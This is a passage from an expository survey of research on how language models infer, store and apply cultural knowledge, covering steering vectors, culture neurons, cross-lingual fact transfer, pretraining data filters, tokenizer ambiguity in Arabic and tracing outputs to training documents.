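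A model that fails to adapt to a user's culture might not have inferred where the user lives, or might have inferred it without using it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) separated these possibilities with conversations in English. In one, the user mentions buying a thermometer at Fnac.com, a French shop, and later asks about the temperature in a picture, which the model should give in Celsius. With one such clue, models from four families could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two they almost always could. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. When the prompt told them to infer the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right unit about as often as they identified the country. This means they could identify the country and had knowledge of its units, but did not combine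 the two without being told to. Smaller models still had trouble with the instruction.

Word frequency would have predicted the models' default currency in this study, but not their default units of speed. When given no clues, the models mostly used metric units, although a search of large web corpora found metric and imperial units of size about equally often, and imperial units of speed in roughly 70% of cases. They used dollars for prices, and "USD" appeared 113 million times in the search, against 58 million for all the other currencies in the study combined.

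### Copying a calculation from one prompt to another

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked inside Gemma 2 9B for the point at which a cultural setting begins to affect the answer. A model of this kind is a stack of layers, each of which updates the list of numbers held for every token. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as a Russian question about whether George or Sergey is a common name here, with the options labelled A and B. Save the numbers that one layer holds for the last token.
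2. Run the model on a target prompt, the same question in English with the options labelled 1 and 2. Without interference, it answers 1, for George.
3. Run the target prompt again, but at the same layer replace the numbers for the last token with the saved ones. Let the model finish its calculation.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

The label the model answers with shows what the copied numbers contained. If the model still answers 1, copying them made no difference. If it answers with a letter, the numbers carried over the finished answer from the Russian prompt. If it answers 2, for Sergey, they carried over only the Russian setting, and the English prompt still determined the form of the answer.

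Copies at early layers had little effect, because later layers overwrote them with information from the rest of the English prompt. Copies at the last layers produced letters. In between, the probability of the localised answer rose sharply at about layer 23 and dropped at about layer 30. The same layers stood out in a comparison of prompts in one language with and without the country named, though the effect was stronger. The language of a question and an explicit mention of the country therefore seem to work through the same part of the network, with language as the weaker signal.

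The researchers copied only the numbers for the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. Their result shows that the setting reaches that token in these layers, but the knowledge that Sergey is a Russian name may come from earlier ones.

The second method uses a steering vector, a direction that the researcher adds to the model's representations while it runs. Veselovsky and colleagues calculated it as a difference of means:

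v = average of h with the country named − average of h without it

Here h is the list of numbers for the last token at a chosen layer. To steer an answer, they replaced h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Suppose h had only two numbers, and two questions gave (2, 1) and (4, 3) when the country was named, and (1, 1) and (1, 3) when it wasn't. The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so v, the difference between them, is (2, 0). The second number depends on the question but not on whether the country is named, so it cancels out. With enough questions, v should mostly contain what naming the country adds.

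The table shows the percentage of localised answers in Gemma 2 9B. The results in the fourth column use an average of the vectors for cultures other than the one being tested.

| Culture | No country named | Steered with its own vector | Steered with other cultures' vectors | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 68% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 67% | 64% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 69% | 86% |
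| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 68% | 91% |

A culture's own vector closed between a quarter and two thirds of the gap to an explicit prompt. The other cultures' vectors also helped, which is odd because they contain nothing about the culture being tested, such as Turkey. To check whether they simply push the model away from the American option, Veselovsky and colleagues used questions whose options all came from different cultures, and found a similar improvement. They suggest that the model has a general direction for adapting to the culture of the prompt's language, but leave a rigorous test to later work.

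Naming the country in the prompt also made models' stories more alike, and another language model judged them more stereotyped. The researchers tested this by having models write 30 versions each of 24 short stories. For Gemma 2 9B in Turkish, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.396 to 0.434 when the prompt named the country. With steering it was 0.411, and the language model judged the steered stories less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than those from explicit prompts. No readers from these cultures assessed the stories. The results suggest that a model can draw on more varied cultural material than it produces when told the user's country.

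### Neurons behind cultural answers

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that help a model answer questions about any culture, and for others tied to one culture. A neuron here is a number that the model calculates within a layer and that influences the layer's output.

Switching off millions of neurons one at a time would take too long. Yamamoto and colleagues instead estimated the effect of each neuron from a single run:

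score = n × (change in the probability of the correct answer per unit change in n)

Here n is the neuron's value. If n is 2 and each increase of 1 in n adds 0.03 to the probability of the correct answer, the neuron's score is 0.06, which is roughly how much that probability would fall if n were zero. The estimate assumes that the probability changes linearly between n and zero.

They calculated these scores on multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries, taken from a test called BLEnD. To correct for neurons that may just help with multiple-choice tests, they subtracted each neuron's score on the same items with the question removed. To exclude neurons that may react to any country name, they used short passages in which the answer is a country mentioned in the text, and discarded the neurons that mattered most there. The highest-scoring of the remaining neurons are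 the "culture-general" ones. To find culture-specific neurons, they repeated the procedure with one country's questions and kept the neurons whose score for that country was at least half a standard deviation above their average for all 16.

The culture-general neurons made up less than 1% of the total in each of six models, and most were in the early and middle layers. The table shows accuracy before and after suppressing them in three of the models. The BLEnD questions in the table are about education, family and holidays, topics the researchers had not used to find the neurons.

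| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% → 38% | 78% → 62% | 80% → 75% | 75% → 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 66% → 36% | 77% → 57% | 82% → 75% | 71% → 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 32% | 71% → 37% | 77% → 52% | 64% → 49% |

The first two tests are about cultural knowledge. Of the general tests, CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and QNLI measures whether a model can tell if a passage contains the answer to a question. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered BLEnD scores by up to 30 points, to near the 25% expected from guessing, while scores on the general tests changed much less in most models. Some loss on CommonsenseQA is expected because it includes cultural questions, such as which island country ferrets are popular in. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, losing 25 and 16 points on the general tests. Suppressing the same number of random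 neurons lowered its scores by only about 4 and 9 points, so at least in that model, the selected neurons do more than support cultural knowledge.

Suppressing the neurons specific to one country usually hurt the model's performance most on questions about that country. Suppressing Mexico's neurons typically affected questions about Spain second most, and other historically or geographically related cultures also tended to share neurons. The pattern was less clear on a test of etiquette.

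The experiment shows that the model needs these neurons for many cultural answers, and the comparison with random neurons rules out general damage as the whole explanation. It doesn't show that the model's cultural concepts are located in them, because a neuron may be necessary because it passes on information from elsewhere. If suppressing one stopped a model from connecting kimonos with Japan, the connection could still be intact in an earlier layer. It would be stronger evidence if activating the neuron during an unrelated prompt made a kimono appear in the output, but the neuron might still only trigger knowledge stored elsewhere.

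The neurons also don't act as a general switch for cultural knowledge. Yamamoto and colleagues looked at the questions that Gemma 3 12B answered correctly with a probability above 50%. The model's top culture-general neuron had a positive score on only 29% of them, scattered across topics and countries. The top neuron for Iran helped with 38% of the Iranian questions. It seems more likely that each neuron contributes to various facts and each fact depends on many neurons. The researchers did not try to find all the neurons behind any single concept.

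Yamamoto and colleagues found more evidence that these parts of the network matter for cultural knowledge when they trained Gemma 3 12B further on general language tasks, changing only about 10% of its weights. The model's cultural scores fell when they changed the parts with the most culture-general neurons, but hardly moved when they changed parts with none. In both cases the model improved at the new task. A developer could therefore damage a model's knowledge of clothing and festivals while training it on something unrelated.

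### Can culture be separated from language?

Because a culture's texts are often in its own language, a neuron that seems to respond to Danish culture may just respond to Danish. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate culture neurons from language neurons. They recorded how often each neuron was active on Wikipedia text in six languages and on cultural material from the six corresponding cultures. They then took the 1% of neurons most selective for particular languages and the 1% most selective for particular cultures, and removed any language neurons from the culture set. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing the remaining neurons caused about 76% as much damage as suppressing all the culture neurons.

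The word "pure" is too strong, however, because the cultural material includes dialects, slang and idioms, which are also features of language. A neuron that responds to Danish slang, but not strongly enough to Danish Wikipedia, would count as a pure culture neuron. Namazifard and Galke also measured damage by how much worse the model predicted the text, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether the model could still answer questions.

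The two studies also disagree about location. Namazifard and Galke found their neurons mainly in the upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues found theirs in the early to middle layers. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the earlier method on Gemma 3 12B, they could not reproduce its result, and suppressing the neurons it selected had a negligible effect on test scores. They suspect that those neurons respond more to characteristic strings of tokens than to cultural content. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers 25 cultural groups and three models that also process images, places the neurons in the early to middle layers too. The evidence currently favors those layers, at least for neurons that affect answers.

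Other methods also suggest a partial separation. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), a simple classifier used Gemma 2 9B's representations to predict which of 22 countries a statement came from. It scored 53.2%, against 4.5% for chance. A perfect score is impossible because some statements, such as "tea is popular", fit several countries. Countries that share a language did not merge into one group, but neighbours overlapped. England, Scotland, Ireland and the UK shared features for British culture, and France, Germany, Italy and Spain shared a feature for European nationalities despite their different languages.

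*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) compares two steering vectors, one towards English and one towards the local culture. When two vectors are at right angles, a push along one has no component along the other. These two came closer to a right angle in deeper layers, where cultural steering also worked best. This result fits Veselovsky and colleagues' finding that a vector calculated from English prompts improves localisation in other languages.

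Because of this separation, a user who writes in the local language may still get an answer that is inaccurate for that society. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates of norms with survey results. Prompts in the local language reduced the error by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on the survey scale. The study also combined four societies with four languages, so models were sometimes asked about one society in the language of another. Prompts in languages other than English sometimes increased the differences between estimates for different societies, but did not consistently make the estimates more accurate.

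### Does knowledge cross from one language to another?

In the pumpkin example, the model has a fact but doesn't use it. A model can also lack a fact in one language because it learned it in another. Gaber and colleagues found that invented facts barely transferred between English and Arabic. Real facts are harder to study, because a model may have read them in both languages.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the checkpoints of OLMo-7B. How often a fact appeared in the corpus largely determined whether the model got it right. In Japanese, a cut-off at 352 documents correctly predicted this for 82% of the facts. But the model got 212 Japanese facts right that fell below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts usually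 appeared often. The model's Japanese and English representations of these facts were also closer to each other than those of rare facts it got wrong.

This apparent transfer began early. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model could already produce more than 60% of these rare but correct facts after 20,000 steps, or 5% of the way through the checkpoints studied. But the facts were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as a place's continent or a person's religion, and a model might guess some of these from a name. Liu and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not change the training data.

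Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, did change the data. They took a model with 572 million weights, trained on English text and code, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. For one version, they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. If the fact was that Einstein died in Princeton, the model never saw Einstein's name in Persian. They then had the model choose among five answers, with wrong options close to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian.

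Their transfer score is the percentage of facts the model got right in Persian among those it got right in English.

| Persian training text | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Without any sentence mentioning a subject | 39.9% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and object | 48.9% |
| Complete | 59.7% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 61.6% |

The 39.9% includes lucky guesses, since even the model with no Persian training scored 27.5%. If that is the success rate for facts that did not transfer, the share x that did transfer satisfies x + (1 − x) × 0.275 = 0.399, which gives about 17%. This rough estimate suggests that about one in six facts known in English became available in Persian. The last row shows that the shortage of Persian text did not cause the low score, since removing unrelated sentences did not lower it.

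The model did worst on facts about Persian culture, scoring 25.0%, compared with 41.5% on facts about globally famous subjects. The 25.0% is based on very few cases, because the model knew only 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts in English and got 6 of those right in Persian. The typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English corpus, compared with 196,000 times for a globally famous one, so there was little English knowledge to transfer. With random wrong options, the model did better on the Persian-related facts, scoring 55.2% compared with 48.7%. Persian names made Iranian answers easy to guess, which supports the doubt about continents and religions in the earlier study.

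The two studies are compatible, since Liu and colleagues describe when transfer begins and consider it limited, while Oji and colleagues measure how limited it is in one small model. A larger model might transfer more, or transfer more easily between languages that share a script. English text would still be a poor source for subjects that rarely appear in it.

### What models know about yokai

The yokai of Japanese folklore are a good example of such a subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* tests 31 models with 809 multiple-choice questions in Japanese. GPT-4o wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and people checked them against the articles and their references. One question is which date is important for the appearance of the Ippondatara. The answer, 20 December, is almost impossible to guess. Another is what a voice calls out when someone tries to leave the Oitekebori,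 and the name suggests the answer, "Leave it".

Models with extra training on Japanese generally scored higher on questions about yokai than other models with similar overall ability in Japanese. The best results tended to come from models trained first on mostly English text, particularly the Llama 3 family, and then given continued pretraining on Japanese text. The study concludes that this continued pretraining is probably the main source of the knowledge. A comparison of two closely matched models gives weaker support. Llama 3.1 8B answered 49.6% of the questions correctly, and the first version of Swallow, a Japanese model built on it, answered 51.1%, a difference of about 12 questions. Further rounds of supervised fine-tuning brought Swallow to 53.8%.

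The study also trained three models with preference optimisation on general instructions translated from English, which were unlikely to mention yokai. Two lost about 4 points. The third, an older Swallow model with 7 billion weights, rose from 34% to 42%. It can hardly have learned about yokai from those data, so it probably became better at using what it already knew, or at choosing one of the four options. One of the other models had started at 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer. A low score on such a test can therefore come from poor test-taking as well as from missing knowledge.

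Knowledge also varied by region within Japan. The 70-billion-weight version of Swallow correctly answered 60% of the questions about yokai from the northern region of Tohoku but only 40% (6 of 15) about those from Okinawa, which was once a separate kingdom. The study did not test models in English, so it is unknown whether a model that can say in Japanese when the Ippondatara appears could also do so in English.

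## What developers decide before training starts

A model can learn about the yokai of Okinawa only from text that its developer has kept. Other people decide what goes online, but the developer decides which pages to use, how much of each language to include and how to split the text into tokens. These decisions can affect what a model learns about a culture even if nobody had culture in mind.

### Which pages reach the corpus

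Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages going back to 2008. FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora made from it, contain 30.9 billion documents sorted by language. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to sort them by country as well, using clues in the web addresses, such as ".fr". They could label only 26% of the documents, partly because many addresses end in ".com". The labels are also rough, since an Egyptian recipe may sit on a French server under a ".com" address. Even the labels rated most reliable matched the country declared in the page's code only 41% of the time.

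Even with that caution, the groups differ enormously in size. English pages linked to Britain form the largest labelled group, with 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa pages linked to Malawi number 546. In 34% of the groups that Al Ghussin and colleagues analysed by topic, more than half of the documents came from a single website. A few groups came entirely from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations.

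Sampling can remove most of the documents about a region. An earlier version of the analysis used a sample that kept only about a fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean seemed to have too few documents on all 14 cultural topics. The full corpus had enough on every topic because it included the English documents missing from the sample. A developer who cuts English to make room for other languages could therefore lose much of what the corpus contains about Jamaica.

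Developers discard most downloaded text before training. DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus, keeps 2.1% of its original pool after removing duplicates and low-quality pages, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Removing duplicates changes the counts that associations depend on. If ten sites carry the same description of a regional dish, this step may leave only one copy, but it would leave all ten descriptions if ten people had each used their own words.

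Developers often judge the quality of web pages with a small classifier, trained to distinguish reference texts they consider good from ordinary pages, and keep the pages that score highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that these filters help because they discard the worst pages, not because the pages they keep resemble the reference texts. The filters also respond to irrelevant features such as length. For *Gaperon* (2025), which documents a family of French and English models, the developers hid 35 benchmark documents in a large web corpus. The classifiers that made training most efficient also tended to rank these documents highest. Such a filter may favour pages that resemble exam questions over a family's account of a festival, though *Gaperon* didn't test this.

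Filters designed for English can fail in other languages. One common rule removes pages whose average word is unusually long or short, but what counts as unusual depends on the language. *FineWeb2* (2025) compares ways of adapting such limits to each language, since a single badly set filter could remove over 75% of a language's text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes the development of an Arabic model, reports that two of the developers' three quality classifiers had high accuracy on one kind of text without correctly identifying a single good page. A classifier that rejects everything can get this result if most of the text is poor.

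A well-known early example of a filter with social side effects is the word list applied to C4, a web corpus that Google researchers built in 2019. The list consists mostly of sexual terms, and the researchers excluded every page that contained a listed term, whatever the context. In a 2021 audit, Jesse Dodge and colleagues showed that such lists also remove harmless text, including pages by gay and transgender people and sex educators. They also found that the C4 list disproportionately removed African American Language, as *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes.

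In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared this list with three other filters, using sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of the four had flagged. The word list had flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It had also flagged 99% of the sentences about Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus had flagged only 8% of them. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the filters systematically erase marginalised groups. But because the sample excludes sentences that no filter flagged, the percentages show how much the results depend on the choice of filter, not how much text about each group a corpus would lose. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged.

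### The mix of languages

Developers also choose how much of each language to include. For *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, developers tested several mixtures of English, Arabic, mathematics, code and synthetic text on a small model, then tried the best candidates on a larger one. They also required the final mixture to include all the Arabic text they had, a requirement that did not come from the tests. They cut synthetic text to 2% to make room for it.

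Adding English to the training data doesn't necessarily harm a model's performance in other languages. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models on 30 languages with different shares of English. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, the loss on other languages stayed roughly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added up to 135 billion tokens of English, performance in the other languages didn't suffer. It depended on how much text those languages had rather than their share of the total. The study used general language tests, so it doesn't show whether knowledge of local customs was preserved equally well.

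Choosing training data by language is also an imprecise way to select a culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the cultural content and the places mentioned in a sample of CulturaX, a multilingual pretraining corpus. The table shows which countries appeared most often in the cultural texts of five languages.

| Language | Most frequent | Second | Third |
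|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Egypt, 19% | Saudi Arabia, 11% | Morocco, 6% |
| English | United States, 18% | India, 8% | United Kingdom, 4% |
| German | Germany, 63% | Austria, 9% | Switzerland, 6% |
| Portuguese | Brazil, 74% | Portugal, 11% | United States, 1% |
| Spanish | Spain, 32% | Mexico, 13% | Argentina, 13% |

Spanish text contains more about Spain than about any other country, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. A developer who doubled the amount of Spanish text without checking where it came from would add far more about Spain than about Mexico, and very little about the smaller countries of Central America. Sahu and colleagues found that adding languages to a dataset kept increasing the number of places it covered, but the share of text with any cultural content soon stopped rising.

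Translation doesn't solve the problem either, because translated pages keep their original subjects. *WAON* (2025) trained models that match images to text on either 10 million captions written in Japanese or 10 million translated into Japanese from English, with the same filtering. The captions written in Japanese mentioned the Japanese concepts in its tests 5 to 12 times as often, and models trained on them recognised those concepts better. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) found that text-only models pretrained on machine-translated text did worse on tasks that require cultural nuance, such as recognising toxic language.

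### What happens when a developer keeps the web address

Corpus builders usually reduce a page to plain text and drop its web address, which often shows where the page comes from. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether this matters. They trained pairs of models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. The models in each pair differed only in whether every training article began with its web address, country and continent.

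The researchers then used 1,700 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They asked both models each question twice, naming a different country each time. A model passed if its preferences shifted towards the right answer in both cases.

| Size of model | Trained without addresses and places | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 6.04% | 7.78% |
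| 3 billion weights | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Keeping the information helped, but tripling the model's size helped far more. Mukherjee and colleagues also report significant gains for the larger model on three of six existing tests of geographic and cultural knowledge, including 13.5 points on BLEnD. The web address alone provided most of the benefit, judging by how well the models predicted unseen articles.

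In the same study, models trained without any news from one continent predicted text from that continent less well, and supplying location labels did not make up for the missing data. For example, labelling an article as Kenyan helps little if the model was trained on nothing from Africa.

Zhang and Liao (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, varied the language of the training text instead. They pretrained models in English, continued the pretraining in other languages under controlled conditions, and tested the models in both languages on knowledge of four non-English-speaking cultures. For languages with little text, knowledge transferred more easily in one direction than the other. Zhang and Liao suggest that this is because cultural facts transfer more easily when they appear more often in the data, and an analysis of the corpora supported this.

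None of these experiments changed only a quality filter and then measured the model's knowledge of a culture. The audits show that filters treat groups differently, and the experiments show that text selection affects cultural knowledge, but the size of a particular filter's effect remains uncertain.

### How a tokenizer can hide a dish

The choice of tokenizer seems to be the decision least related to culture. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single characters, merging the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeating this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain in pieces. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, so adding Arabic tokens seems to be a clear benefit to Arabic speakers. AceGPT's developers added them when they adapted Meta's Llama 2.

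Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that it can backfire. They collected 58,086 names of foods, drinks, places, people, authors, sports clubs and religious sites associated with Arab or Western culture, each in Arabic and English. They inserted these names into real posts from X, formerly Twitter, and asked models to pick them out. For example, a model had to name the dish in a post about someone's lunch.

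One of the dishes is Makloube, whose name also means "flipped" in Arabic. A model found Makloube in the English version of a post but missed it in the Arabic version. The same model found "lasagna", which has no second meaning in either language, in both versions.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. A positive gap means that the model did better on Western names.

| Type of name | Arab names, in Arabic | Western names, in Arabic | Gap in Arabic | Gap in English |
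|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 14.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 14.0 | −0.7 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | −4.5 | −1.4 |

The model therefore trailed by 14.9 points on Arab places in Arabic but by only 1.3 in English. If it simply knew less about the Arab world, the English gap should have been large too. The food category as a whole shows hardly any gap, so Makloube illustrates a mechanism but isn't a typical result for dishes. Naous and Xu also tested which names models rated as likely in posts where only Arab names fit. The models' preference for Western names was weaker in English in nearly all cases, although food and drink remained difficult in both languages.

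### Why very common words cause trouble

Models usually learn an association better when it appears more often in the training text. Naous and Xu counted Arab names in mC4, a public web corpus, because the models' training data were not available. The models were most accurate on names that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. Accuracy was lower for some very rare names, but it also fell for names that appeared more than a million times. That second drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

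Many common place names in Arab countries are also ordinary Arabic words. One place's name also means "proposed", so most occurrences of the word don't refer to the place. Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent place names from each Arab country and used a dictionary to find those with other meanings. Models with about 70 billion weights barely reached 70% accuracy on the ambiguous names, while most models reached nearly 90% on the others. Llama 3.3 did best on places in countries such as the Comoros, where place names come from Comorian and are rarely also Arabic words. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% in the countries with the most ambiguous names.

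Arabic words can have further meanings in Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish, which also use the Arabic script. The Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for example, is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". The more often the name of an Arab place or dish appeared in text in these languages, the worse the models did. The effect was weaker for first names, probably because they are often first names in the other languages too.

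The tokenizer makes the problem worse. Models did worse on place names that formed a single token than on names split into several, especially when the single token was also an ordinary word. Among the models compared, those with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies handled single-token names best, and accuracy dropped for very large vocabularies. The effect was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, with a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens. Naous and Xu suggest that a larger vocabulary turns more of the frequent words into single tokens, so the dish and the adjective enter the network as the same token.

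This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A word split into three tokens also looks the same in both senses, so the model has to use the surrounding words to tell them apart whether the word is one token or several. Single-token names are also the most common ones, so some of their difficulty may come from frequency. The models with larger vocabularies also differed in training data and design. Isolating the tokenizer's effect would require training the same model on the same text with several vocabulary sizes, which Naous and Xu did not do.

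### Why more text alone would not be enough

Suppose the Arabic word for Makloube appears 100,000 times in a corpus and refers to the dish 2,000 times. Doubling the corpus with similar text would give 4,000 mentions of the dish and 196,000 of the other meaning. The dish would still account for 2% of uses, and the tokenizer would still give both meanings the same token. The extra examples might help the model learn which surrounding words indicate a dish, and larger models did handle ambiguous names better. But a developer would probably achieve more by adding texts about food, or by changing how the model handles the word, than by adding general Arabic text.

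More English text about Makloube is unlikely to help much either. Gaber and colleagues found that models barely transferred invented facts from one language to another, even between two copies of English that used different token numbers. The transfer score between the two copies (the relative value of reading a fact in the other language) was −2.6%, which amounts to no transfer. It was still −0.1% when both copies used the same documents, and −1.5% in a model with 7 billion weights.

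Changing the tokens worked better. Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one before training, then converted the model's output back, so users would still read and write Arabic. The transfer score between English and Arabic rose from 0.9% to as much as 12.6%, still far from full sharing.

These results are compatible with those of Naous and Xu, who found that sharing tokens between Arabic and Persian was part of the problem. A shared token helps if it stands for the same thing in both languages, as in a translation dictionary, but causes confusion if it stands for a town in one and a weight in the other. Ordinary tokenizers merge characters by frequency, regardless of meaning, so they can produce either result.

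### The same text in a different network

Two developers who used identical text and the same tokenizer would still produce different models. They might choose different architectures (the number of layers and weights and how these connect) or present the text in a different order. They would probably also use different random seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator and so determine the initial weights. Developers choose architectures for speed and general performance, and they choose seeds arbitrarily.

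A model's size affects how much repetition it needs. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo-1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B to form reliable linear structures, although both had learned from the Dolma corpus. Size can also determine whether filtering helps or hurts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that training on the unfiltered pool overtook training on filtered versions as models grew, and did so earlier for larger models. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, attribute such reversals to repetition. A filtered corpus is small, so long training runs have to reuse it until the model learns little more from it. A large model might therefore benefit from a page about a village festival that would be useless to a small one.

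Gaber and colleagues changed the architecture more directly. They made each pair of matching tokens in their two copies of English share part of the lists of numbers that represent them, without changing the facts or wording of the documents. The transfer score was 8.6% with 20% of each list shared and 82.7% with 50% shared, and it approached 100% as the lists became identical.

The order of the text seems to matter less, at least for general ability. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on four schedules. One schedule included all languages from the start. The others began with English, with four major languages, or with English followed by those four. Whenever new languages were added, performance on the earlier ones temporarily declined. By the end, the loss on the remaining languages was about the same for every schedule. The models did better on English under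 some schedules, but only because those schedules contained more English. But these results are averages over a great deal of text. Because models partly forget facts between exposures, the order could still determine whether a model remembers a garment that the corpus mentions only a few times.

Initial weights can have lasting effects. When Gaber and colleagues gave matching tokens in the two copies of English the same initial weights and let them change during training, the transfer score was 78.6% instead of −2.6%. This shows that networks trained on the same kind of text can share knowledge very differently because of their initial weights. It doesn't measure how much models normally vary from seed to seed, because an ordinary random seed would never produce such a match.

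Small effects are hard to interpret because results may vary with the random seed used in training. Mukherjee and colleagues used one fixed seed for all their training runs, which kept the comparison fair but did not show how much the results would vary with other seeds. They averaged the results on the paired questions over five random orders of the answer options, which reduces chance variation in the test but not in the training. Their smaller model's gain of 1.7 points could be somewhat larger or smaller with another seed, and they name repeated training runs as a next step.

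### Do different models end up with the same concepts?

Some researchers expect such differences to matter less as models improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different architectures and training data increasingly come to represent the same things as similar, because they are all modelling the same world. They called this the "Platonic representation hypothesis". If it is right, two good models should place kimonos close to obi sashes and far from laptops, whatever their seeds. However, the agreement Huh's team measured between image and language models was still far from complete.

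Gaber and colleagues compared two copies of English inside one network. The copies had developed similar structures, and a single linear transformation could map much of one onto the other. Yet the numbers for matching tokens did not correspond, and facts learned in one copy were unavailable in the other. A similar arrangement of concepts is therefore not enough for knowledge to be shared. Because the test involved only one network and one language, it provides little evidence about how similar separate models become.

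Models may also resemble each other because they were trained on the same pages, since many developers draw on the same web archive and apply similar filters. A single shared world explains agreement least well for culture, where the right answer to a question such as when the school year starts depends on the country. Two models could also represent Makloube's relation to other dishes in much the same way while only one of them recognises its name in an Arabic sentence.

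## Tracing an output back to training documents

Suppose a model writes that the left side of a kimono folds over the right. If a blog post in its training data contains exactly those words, the post matches the output. If a museum guide explains the rule in other words, the guide supports the output. A document helped cause the output if training without it would have made the model less likely to write the sentence. The same page may do all three, or only some of them. If thousands of other pages explain the rule, the blog post may have made no difference. A shop page that never mentions the rule may still have contributed by helping the model learn which words belong with kimonos.

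In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) distinguished passages that state a fact from passages that make a model more likely to produce it. They pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of English web text, then searched for the passages behind thousands of facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank texts by the words they share with a query, was better at finding passages that state the fact. Their own method, TrackStar, was better at finding passages that raised the probability, including some that merely mentioned a common name or the right kind of relation. The difference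 narrowed with larger models and longer training. The extra step measures the effect of repeating a passage, which isn't quite the same as the effect of leaving it out of the training data.

### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of the open OLMo models, several trillion tokens, for passages that appear word for word in an answer. The search is fast, about 4.5 seconds per answer, because it uses a suffix array. This index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. For each word of the answer, the tool looks for the longest stretch starting there that occurs in the corpus, then discards any stretch that lies inside a longer one.

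*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work, illustrates this with a short biography of Celine Dion. One matching stretch is "Born on March 30, 1968, in", which probably comes from pages about her. Another is "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from a page about almost any singer.

OLMoTrace can also miss a source that uses slightly different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables, each of which interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did better than a rival tool on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of ranking quality.

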